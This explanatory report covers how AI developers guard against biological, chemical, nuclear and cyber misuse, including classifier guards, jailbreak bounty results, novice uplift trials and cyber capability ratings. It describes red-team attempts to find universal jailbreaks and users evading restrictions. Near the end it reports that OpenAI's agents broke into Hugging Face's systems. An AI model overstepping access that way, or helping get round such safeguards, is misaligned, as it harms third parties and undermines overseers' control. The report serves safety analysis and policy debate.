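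Anthropic concedes that a non-expert could get a good plan in a short session and then carry it out over months without the model. The company considers this less likely and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance and against routes to a weapon other than the ones it studied. It also considered an attacker who buys a secret jailbreak on the black market, abuses a trusted user's exemption or steals the weights, and judged each of these unlikely. It gave no probabilities for any of these judgements. Anthropic states that nobody can yet quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, and it chose the looser goal of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It counts only the harm that AI adds to what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023.

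### A CBRN policy with a biology guard

The threshold applied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and the main text of the May 2025 announcement describes the classifier guards as blocking a narrow class of CBRN information. But according to a footnote in Anthropic's longer report, the guards at first covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to some of the others.

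In May 2025, Anthropic had hardened Opus 4 in only one of the four domains in its own threshold, biological weapons. Requests for help with a pathogen were subject to the full set of protections, while requests for help with a nerve agent were subject to the model's trained refusals and the other ASL-2 measures, but no additional safeguard built for chemical weapons.

### The experiments behind the guards

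Much of the public evidence that such guards could work came from tests on chemical weapons, or on CBRN weapons in general. In the first experiment, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total. Participants had to extract answers to ten CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail the same model would give without safeguards. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions.

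This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automatically generated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of attempts of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. This was the early guard that added nearly a quarter to the computing bill. Its 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

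The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the low refusal rate were therefore recorded on different systems. Human testers in that study never attacked the practical version, which had the low refusal rate.

A later public challenge partly filled the gap. Participants tried to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions past another early guard. Anthropic counted 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four of whom succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. Universal jailbreaks therefore existed, but finding one took a skilled person more than a working week on average. Anthropic later offered up to $26,000 for reporting one, which is at most $520 an hour for 50 hours' work.

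The guard that protected Opus 4 was a different, smaller one that had to make fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that it might be less robust than the earlier results implied. Before release, the company tested it on about 10,000 prompts, made by disguising 25 harmful questions from a biology expert in many known ways. The guard blocked 99.7% of them. It blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two published sets on hazardous biology and virology, but those sets omit the most dangerous material by design, so a guard that blocked every question in them would be blocking too much.

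Anthropic also measured how quickly it could repair a guard. Its staff took reported attacks, had a language model generate variations on them, and trained the guard on the result. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the rate of false alarms on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If every repair did this, biologists would gradually lose more of the model's help, although Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology would prevent it.

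By January 2026 a successor had replaced these systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that it adds 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of guards did. They measured its 0.05% refusal rate over a month in which it flagged conversations with a live model without interrupting them. It guards against CBRN questions in general.

The gain in robustness is less certain than the reduction in cost. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older guard in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new guard in 198,000. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the new guard were no better than the old one, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to estimate the new rate precisely.

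### How the four weapons differ

Anthropic has not published the threat models that led it to start with biology, but the differences among the four weapons explain much of the choice.

| Weapon | Spreads between people | Materials | Detectability | Deaths in the best-known attacks by private groups or individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Some agents do | Small quantities, which can multiply | Preparation resembles ordinary laboratory work, and victims fall ill days later | 5 (anthrax letters, 2001) |
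| Chemical | No | Large quantities for mass harm, with international controls on key ingredients | Bulk purchases may attract notice, and victims usually fall ill quickly | 22 (Aum Shinrikyo, 1994 and 1995) |
| Radiological | No | Radioactive sources from medicine or industry, under licence | Instruments can detect radiation | None known |
| Nuclear | No | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, mostly under state control | Production needs large facilities | None |

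Contagion matters most. A chemical weapon can harm only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants ten times the victims needs roughly ten times the material or a much better way of spreading it. A contagious disease spreads from person to person without further action by the attacker. If ten people catch a hypothetical disease and each case infects two others, the tenth generation of infections contains 10,240 people (10 × 2¹⁰).

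Another factor is how hard the materials are to get, which was part of OpenAI's reason for moving nuclear weapons off its tracked list. Materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, and knowledge is more of one, so a model that supplies knowledge removes more of the difficulty. Chemical weapons fall in between. Their makers need recipes, but they also have to obtain controlled ingredients, produce large quantities and avoid poisoning themselves.

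Past attacks fit this picture only in part. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with money, premises and trained scientists, released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 22 people, counting victims who died years later, and injured many more. The group also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these attempts failed completely, and nobody is known to have died from them.

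In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' source. If the FBI was right, the deadliest recent biological attack was carried out by a specialist, the kind of person who least needs a chatbot's help.

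### Whether few deaths count against the priority

Chemical weapons in private hands have killed more people on record than biological ones, and guns and ordinary explosives have killed far more than either. A developer that ranked domains by past deaths would therefore not start with biology.

The record of past attacks is consistent with very different levels of risk. When something has not happened in *n* years, statisticians treat a yearly rate of up to about 3/*n* as plausible. No private group has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the past 50 years, so the true rate could be as high as 6% a year, but it could also be 0.01%. If such an attack killed a million people, expected deaths would be 60,000 a year at the first rate and 100 at the second.

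Past attacks also provide little evidence about the kind that developers fear. Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person the way influenza does, so neither Aum Shinrikyo's failures nor the anthrax letters show what a contagious agent would do. Pandemics that arose without an attacker are a better guide to the possible losses, but not to how easily someone could start one on purpose.

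Although pathogens have always been around, very few groups have seriously tried to use them as weapons. This history is evidence that attempts are rare, and it should lower estimates of the yearly risk. It is weaker evidence about how often attempts would succeed with a capable model's help. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is ambiguous on this point. If its scientists lacked instructions that a model could give, such an attack is easier now than the historical record suggests. If they lacked hands-on laboratory skill, a model might not have been enough help. Researchers run uplift trials to find out which obstacle matters more.

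A small death toll is therefore a poor reason to drop biology from the list. But rarity can't justify prioritizing it either, because the same could be said of every imagined catastrophe that has never happened. The case for biology rests on contagion, how little material attackers need, and an estimate of how much AI would help them, which Anthropic itself described in 2025 as uncertain and "not yet empirically established".

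### A separate monitor for nuclear weapons

To address nuclear weapons risks, Anthropic began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. That autumn, a presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. NNSA staff spent a year adversarially testing Claude models in a secure environment.

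They then listed warning signs that distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the agency checked its results on hundreds of artificial conversations. This method partly addresses the difficulty that OpenAI cited over classified knowledge, because Anthropic's staff did not need to know the secrets to recognise someone asking for them.

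Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result on 21 August, three months after the biology guard. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning test conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. For these figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test conversations must have been harmful. If there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless, and by the same 3/*n* rule, zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4%. That rate would be far too high for a public service, where almost every conversation is innocent.

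In use, the classifier raised false alarms during a period of news about the Middle East, flagging people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic described this classifier as an experimental addition to its wider search for misuse, monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic. This was much lighter than the biology classifier, which checked every conversation with Opus 4 and cut off answers. Lighter monitoring suits a domain where physical obstacles already stop most people and the government would want to know who was asking.

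### The policy in 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy since Opus 4, rewriting it in February 2026 and, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), changing the threshold for novel weapons in May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two weapons thresholds, both covering only chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear and radiological weapons no longer have their own threshold, much as in OpenAI's framework.

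The lower threshold covers known weapons and still assumes an attacker with an undergraduate degree. For models that reach it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with safeguards at least as robust as its first ones. Because attackers learn and models improve, safeguards only as robust as the first would protect less each year. Anthropic also expects to be able to argue that its models do not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

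The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The assumed attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace the expert such a team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic plans protections of at least ASL-3 strength for this threat, covering a wider set of uses, and in 2026 it blocked a wider area of biology on a model called Claude Fable 5. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt safeguards that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

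The question that Anthropic left open in May 2025 is still open. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and admits that its own uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

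## Do AI models help people make biological weapons?

Anthropic built its first biology safeguards without knowing whether its model could help anyone make a weapon. Researchers have tried to find out by running experiments that measure counterfactual uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than they would without it. The participants have mostly been people with little or no laboratory training.

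### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same tasks, but only one group may use AI models. The split is random because people who choose to work with a chatbot may already be more able or more determined than people who don't, and researchers would then mistake that difference for help from the model. The comparison group can use everything else that a person without AI would have, above all the internet. If they couldn't go online, researchers would count facts that anyone can look up as help from the model.

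*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, run by the non-profit Active Site. Participants were given harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. The tasks followed the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring out small volumes of dye, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence.

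Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that such studies are rare because they can take months to plan and run. The team wanted a laboratory test because untrained people more often lack practical skill than knowledge.

Proxy tasks cover only part of what an attacker has to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying one project through. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biology, says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway. An attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She thinks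 the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test.

### What 153 novices achieved

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Active Site assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to use only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them laboratory safety and told them what to produce, but not how to produce it. They had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

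The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without classifier guards, so the trial tested what unguarded models could add. The researchers blocked every known AI tool for the comparison group, including AI-generated search summaries. They also blocked email and messaging for both groups, so nobody could ask an expert. Participants knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their samples did not.

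Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison is less reliable, because people dropped out after the random split and having AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because the steps are successive stages of the same tasks, these results amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence.

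### Why the trial leaves the question open

So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

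Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI gives some benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, because there were too few successes for the planned one, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result would be.

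How much a factor of 1.42 matters depends on the chance of success without the AI model. If a novice has one chance in a million of making a weapon, the AI model adds less than half a chance in a million. Gains could also compound over the many steps of an attack, though the trial gives little support for this. Five independent steps with a 1.42-fold gain on each would make success nearly six times as likely. But for the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a factor of 1.32, well below the 2.9 that multiplying three such gains would give.

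Forecasters expect laboratory uplift to raise the risk of an outbreak, but by a smaller factor. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an opinion, and they had overestimated how many novices would finish, but a doubling would still be a large increase in the chance of a pandemic.

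### Untrained hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by watching and practising and find hard to put into words, may explain the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

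Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. They frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

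In autumn 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, an analysis of the participants' transcripts. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

How long the 2025 result stays useful depends on what caused the failures. A better model can stop recommending the wrong reagent, but it cannot give a novice manual skill. The more the failures came from bad advice, the less the result applies to models released a year later.

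Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so telling novices to ask more questions probably would not have been enough.

### Novices working at a computer

A second study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically each did one long coding task, with or without AI. Participants had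 up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 (10 on written questions, 47 on coding tasks) |
| Assignment | Random, one group per person | The 10 alternated, the 47 had one condition each |
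| What they produced | Physical samples | Answers and computer files |
| Safeguards | Classifier guards off | Models as participants found them |
| Estimated effect of AI | 1.42 times the success rate per task (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |

The larger figure has its own weaknesses. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Much of the evidence comes from only ten people, although each answered both with and without AI, so differences in ability don't affect the comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the novices' higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

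Even so, these flaws alone can't explain so large a gap between the studies. In a computer-based task, the model can do nearly all the work. On a widely used test of troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices could have scored higher by copying the model's answers. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the procedure, notice when it goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice.

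Errors also matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, because one wrong reagent can spoil a week of work. Experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the dual-use information they needed. Most of the models predated Anthropic's hardened biology guard, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model to have it. The figure therefore shows that ordinary refusals did little to hinder participants, but it provides almost no evidence about hardened safeguards.

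### Five cases among working scientists

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model, but not who would want to misuse one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five real cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private firm had published such evidence before.

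The first case began in May 2026, when the biology guard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and banned its accounts. The platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

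In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The guard blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.

The third user got Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposal was about how the virus family that includes smallpox disables the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the guard did not block it.

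The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread between people. One researcher built a system for optimising venom molecules and said it was for finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The guard barely interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was new research by specialists.

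None of this establishes that anyone meant to build a weapon, and the headline of the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* goes further than the evidence. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. According to the article, Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because the company was unsure of their aims.

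The scientists' secrecy is ambiguous too. All five cases involved users in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, so anyone there had to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. Their requests for vague progress reports are harder to explain, but scientists on state projects may have ordinary reasons for confidentiality. Researchers may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

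Anthropic also chose which five cases to present. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check how it chose or interpreted the five cases, and it uses them to argue for measures it already favours, such as checking users' institutions and retaining their data. The cases are good evidence that scientists doing sensitive work want these models enough to evade restrictions. But nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude, so the cases are weak evidence of uplift.

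### If the users of concern are already trained

A virologist with a laboratory needs much less help than the novices Anthropic designed its first safeguard to stop. There are far fewer virologists, and fewer still who would want to cause an epidemic, but one who tried would be more likely to succeed than a novice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and raises a specialist's chance by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%. AI would then add 100 times as much risk to each attempt by a specialist as to each attempt by a novice, so a group of specialists would add as much risk as a group of novices 100 times its size. A trial that found no uplift among novices would not rule out this added risk from specialists.

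Specialists may also get more from the same model. They can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise question and try the advice at once, while the novices in the Active Site trial struggled with all three. But specialists already know much of what the model could tell them. A model that saves a professor a week on a grant application speeds up his research but doesn't enable him to do anything new.

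Blocking dangerous answers works less well against trained users, because their questions look like ordinary science. RAND (2026) recommends different defences for different attackers. Cutting off information and materials may stop someone acting alone, but a well-funded group or a state is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught. Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only through trusted access.

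### What the developers conclude

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CB-1, covers AI models helping novices make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers models helping expert teams make new ones. In September 2026, the company treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2.

Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and applies the protections for it, but it has not shown that a novice with Claude could produce a weapon. The verdict on CB-2 has become less secure. Tests clearly showed that Anthropic's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but Anthropic writes that the evidence for its current models "is no longer certain".

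OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. In April 2026, biosecurity experts described alarming answers from several chatbots. All three companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the companies think harm is unlikely but still worth guarding against, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell how large the companies think the risk is.

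### The sceptics and the precautionary reply

Sceptics can point out that the only large randomised laboratory trial found no significant uplift, even though its participants had models without safeguards, working equipment and free materials. A real novice would have neither the equipment nor the free materials. The experts' alarming transcripts don't show that chatbots help novices. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, but he could judge and use those answers in a way that a novice could not. Nobody measured what he could have found without the chatbot. The restrictions also affect real scientists, some of whom warn that tighter limits could slow drug discovery.

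People who favor precaution first point out that the evidence is dated. Models have improved since Hong and colleagues did their study, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. RAND adds that some safeguards take years to build, so a government or company that waits until the danger is undeniable won't have them ready in time. Such a delay is more harmful because an epidemic can't be undone.

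This is a good argument for acting before the proof is complete, but developers could use the same reasoning to justify any restriction for any length of time, because no trial can rule out every small uplift. Developers who rely on it should state what result would lead them to relax the safeguards.

AI clearly helps novices solve biology problems on a computer. Whether it helps them much in the lab is unknown, and there is almost no controlled evidence about specialists. On current evidence, biology meets the uplift criterion only if it is enough that uplift hasn't been ruled out. Developers who strengthen safeguards in biology first are applying the criterion this way, and are relying mainly on how terrible and irreversible a successful attack would be.

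### The missing trial

No one has published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. To be more informative than the first trial, a new one would have to be much larger or measure something other than completion. If 6.6% of the comparison group finished, as in the first trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 1,600 to detect a 1.4-fold rise. Running a longer trial, or scoring partial progress by criteria set in advance, would be more practical. Participants would also need better training in using the models than the four hours given in 2025.

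METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and helped with the Active Site trial, says the main obstacle to such studies is a shortage of people who can run them. The trial took a team of four more than a year. Money is probably less of an obstacle. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

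GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, because a careful study takes longer than the interval between model releases. It also recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts. These will be substantially harder to design, because a task has to be difficult enough that a trained virologist might fail without AI, but safe enough for hundreds of people to attempt.

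## Cyberattacks: from light protection to blocking by default

Developers strengthened their safeguards against cyberattacks later than those against biological weapons, even though evidence about cyberattacks is easier to collect because testers can let a model attack a practice network without endangering anyone. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. That year, developers mostly relied on training models to refuse, monitoring use and banning accounts. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking most offensive cyber work by default and allowing it only for users they had vetted.

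### Why cyber had lighter protection

The best reason for light protection was that defenders and attackers ask the same questions. A hospital's security team and an intruder both want to know whether a flaw in the hospital's software would let someone in, and a safeguard that reads only the question can't tell them apart. Security researchers have also long held that finding flaws and responsibly publishing them helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government takes the same view. But the overlap is incomplete, since hardly any defender needs new ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The overlap justifies drawing the line carefully within the domain but does little to justify leaving all of it lightly protected.

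People can also repair most of the damage from the average cyberattack, but developers build hardened safeguards for the worst ones, which can do irreversible harm. If an attack closes an emergency department, patients may die before the computers are restored. A long power cut can kill people who depend on heating or medical equipment. Nobody can take back secrets that a spy has copied.

Repairing the underlying flaw takes time too. Anthropic used to give software makers 90 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and in November 2026 it announced a cut to 30 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company said the old deadline was based on two assumptions that were no longer true: that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic will agree on separate timetables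 for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, so repairs are often slowest where an attack would do the most lasting harm.

Another reason was that models added little to the tools hackers already had. This was reasonable in early 2025, but any new model could change it. In October 2025, The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reported that Anthropic's newest model found new software flaws about 5% of the time, up from 2% for its predecessor. With repeated attempts, it found new flaws in more than a third of the projects tested. *Anthropic Puts Claude 4.5 on Cyber Defense Frontlines* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had doubled in six months.

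Almost every programmer deals with security at some point, so cyber has a huge number of legitimate users. Mistaken blocks therefore do more harm than they do in biology. As a hypothetical example, suppose a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of 10 million innocent requests and catches 95% of 10,000 malicious ones. It would block 100,000 innocent requests and 9,500 malicious ones, or about ten innocent requests for every malicious one.

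A large number of attackers makes protection harder, but it is still a reason to have it, because each safeguard becomes more useful. If there were 100,000 malicious requests in the same example, the ratio would fall to about one to one. Protection is harder because more people are looking for a jailbreak, and whoever finds one can share it.

### From an espionage campaign to a "Critical" rating

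Reports of misuse came before the capabilities that later alarmed developers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for extortion, fraud and espionage. On 13 November, it said it had disrupted a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance and government. It attributed the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state.

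Some security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure*, a commentary from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, lists their objections. The hackers worked so fast and noisily that they were likely to attract attention, which is unusual for spies. Anthropic published few technical details that others could check, and AI companies can profit when customers fear AI attacks. Thoughtworks still took the warning seriously, and inferred that Anthropic's protections against biological and nuclear weapons had no working equivalent for cyberattacks. Even if Anthropic's account is right, the campaign is weak evidence of uplift, because state groups already employ skilled hackers.

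The evidence about capability changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that, before release, the model had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution, like the one Anthropic had taken for biology with Opus 4.

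In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The group began with about 50 members. By the time Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200, members had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

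The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company.

Anthropic then began automatically blocking cyber requests on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could use. A post on the blog jcmunera.pages.dev quotes the company's announcement that the model's safeguards detect and block prohibited and high-risk uses. Anthropic had also tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at offensive work than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

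In June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Such safeguards had to be strong, but also precise enough to avoid blocking useful work. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. To make them that strong, Anthropic accepted that they would block many harmless requests.

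OpenAI reached a similar point on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

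On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the test material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In tests led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running the browser. These are OpenAI's own results, and OpenAI sells AI for cyber defence, so it may have a reason to exaggerate Astra's abilities. But the rating also delayed a product the company wanted to sell, which makes exaggeration less likely.

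In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and continued other work under stricter controls. Some of the new safeguards monitor the model itself for harmful actions, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July.

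When OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name these organisations. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Classifiers and offline monitoring provide further protection when the model does not refuse.

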